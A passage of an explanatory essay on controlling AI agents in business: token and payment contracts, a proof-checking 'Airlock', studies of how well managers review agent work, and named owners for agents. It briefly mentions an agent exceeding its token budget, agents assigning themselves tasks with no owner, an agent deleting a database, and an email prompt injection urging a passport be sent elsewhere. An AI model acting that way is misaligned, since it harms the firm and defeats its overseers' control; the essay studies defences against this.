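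This program can act only between steps. Nobody knows how much text a model will process in a step until the step is over. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (pieces of text) had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. Payments are easier to control because their amounts are known in advance, so the payment tool can reject any that are too large.

Ye and Tan tested the idea on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens on average. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without a contract. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality. The agents without a contract were also allowed six rounds of revision instead of three, so some of the reduction in tokens may come from stopping earlier. On 50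 logic puzzles, success rose from 70% under the tightest contract to 86% under the loosest, which suggests strict limits on computing can make an agent's work worse.

These contracts would have stopped the $47,000 loop, but they would need a rule about payees to stop an agent that paid the wrong people while staying within its budget.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. The parties write their conditions in a formal language. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break them. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the Airlock can be much simpler than the agent.

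Let C be the agreed conditions and v what the agent can currently see. The agent has to prove that

if the true state s looks like v and satisfies C, and the action could lead from s to s′, then s′ also satisfies C.

It must prove this for every possible s and s′, including states during the action. Suppose C caps unapproved payments to new payees at 20,000 dollars a day, including fees, and the agent has already sent 17,000. It now requests a payment of 2,900 dollars, for which the bank may charge up to 50. The total can't exceed 19,950, so a proof exists and the payment goes through. If the agent tried to pay 4,000 dollars instead, the total could reach 21,050, so no valid proof would exist and the Airlock would reject the request.

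In the paper's example, an agent arranges a family's trip and may send their passport only to the consulate. An email contains hidden instructions to send the passport elsewhere. The Airlock rejects the action because the recipient isn't approved, even though it doesn't recognise the email as an attack. The same method would stop an invoice agent from paying a fraudster's account if the contract listed the permitted accounts.

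Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold at every moment, even if the agent is hostile, provided that four assumptions are true.

| Assumption | What it means for the illustrative firm |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It never accepts a false proof |
| The description of each tool is complete | It includes every fee, delay and error that could occur |
| The contract starts and continues safely between the agent's actions | The day begins within the limit, and the Airlock's own steps don't break it |
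| The Airlock runs as designed | Nobody has altered it, and no payment skips the check |

The Airlock can protect the firm's actual money only if its records match what happens at the bank and the agent has no other way to reach the bank. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to assign each assumption to someone who can be held responsible for it, or to accept the risk openly. The bank might be responsible for accepting payments only from the Airlock, and the company that hosts the Airlock for keeping the agent inside it. The firm still relies on promises from companies, which courts can enforce, but no longer needs one from the agent.

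The software will also enforce a badly written contract. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An invoice contract could limit spending correctly and still allow payment for goods that never arrived. If the contract relies on another AI model to judge whether an invoice is genuine, the Airlock will apply the contract even when that model's judgment is wrong.

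The researchers had a computer check their definitions and proofs, but they haven't tested the system in a working business. The illustrative firm doesn't need the system for a daily limit, since the bank can compare two numbers. Proofs could be more useful when the conditions are complicated, or when a customer and a vendor don't trust each other. For example, the Airlock could hold the vendor's fee until the agent proved that the agreed work was complete.

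### How well people check

Most of these limits leave some decisions to a person, and people don't check everything equally well. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether calling an AI agent an employee changes how carefully managers review its work. Their example is an accounts-payable agent named Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders and writes a recommendation. A manager has to approve each payment.

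Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that researchers surveyed 1,261 finance and human resources managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly told managers that they came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

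The label made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample, but it did affect managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts (23% of those surveyed). The table shows approximate results for this group. Accuracy is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
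|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Managers' accuracy fell by about 16%, and requests for another review rose by 44%. The researchers' Harvard Business Review article, summarised in Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors. Accuracy didn't fall in the same way when managers believed a human employee had done the work, so the usual trust in a subordinate doesn't explain the result.

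Some of the extra requests for help were sensible, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors. But Wiles also sees avoidance. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

The result deserves some caution. If the group made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it had only about 190 managers, or about 60 per label. The researchers didn't randomly assign organisations to put agents on their charts, so these managers may differ in other ways, although company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI didn't produce the same pattern. Across the whole sample, managers who believed they were checking a tool's output had an accuracy of only 0.48, which may be more worrying. A firm shouldn't assume that human approval stops most bad payments,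 whatever it calls the agent.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if both people check the work. If each independently catches half of the bad payments, together they catch 75%. If the first approves everything because a colleague will look later, they catch 50% and suppliers wait longer to be paid, and if the second also relies on the first, they catch none.

Reviewers may also check less as agents improve. Suppose an agent misdirects one payment in 1,000, catching each mistake saves the firm 4,000 dollars, and a careful check takes two minutes. A reviewer then works about 33 hours to find one mistake, which costs about 1,300 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. The checks are worth doing, but the reviewer sees 999 correct payments for every wrong one. If the agent improves to one mistake in 10,000, finding each one costs more than 13,000 dollars, and checking every payment costs more than it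 saves.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Workers can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even as the AI gets better at the task, because they bear the effort of checking while the organisation wants the result. The organisation should therefore concentrate its reviewers on large payments and new payees, and check a random sample of the rest.

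People can also review only a limited amount of work in a given time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that groups of agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene.

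The illustrative firm can test its reviewers by mixing false invoices, with payment disabled, in with the real ones and counting how many they catch. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten in the morning and four out of ten in the afternoon, the firm should give that person fewer invoices to check. Agents are also becoming harder to monitor, so the firm should prefer limits that work even when nobody notices a problem.

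### A named person for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. Otherwise, employees may blame the agent, which can't bear the consequences. Krass reports that staff at one organisation ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

A named owner can receive alerts, rerun the tests after an update and switch the agent off. Penalties can also influence the owner, but not the agent. Nearly all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed agreed that companies should start by listing their agents and who owns each one. Some of these companies had created thousands of agents, and practitioners feared that some agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to stop them.

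Naming an owner for an AI agent can be almost worthless if the owner can't control it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) argues that many organisations have named an executive for AI governance without any evidence that the person has real authority. An owner needs the power to stop the agent and lower its limits without asking permission, access to records the agent can't change, and enough time to read them.

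An owner who lacks the authority to limit an agent, or information about what it can do, becomes a scapegoat. Suppose the accounts manager asks for a daily limit on new payees and the finance director refuses because it would delay suppliers. If the agent then sends $800,000 to a fraudster, dismissing the manager punishes someone who tried to prevent the loss and leaves the director free to make the same decision again. At PocketOS, Crane had created the token himself and, by his account, got no warning that it could delete a database. Naming an employee as the agent's owner would have given the company someone else to blame but would not have made its data safer.

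To avoid this, the firm can record who set each limit, who refused a stricter one and why. After a loss, it should ask what the owner could have done with the powers and time available, and hold the director responsible for the rest. It should judge the owner on late payments as well as wrong ones, because an owner who is blamed for every mistake and gets no credit for speed has good reason to approve nothing.
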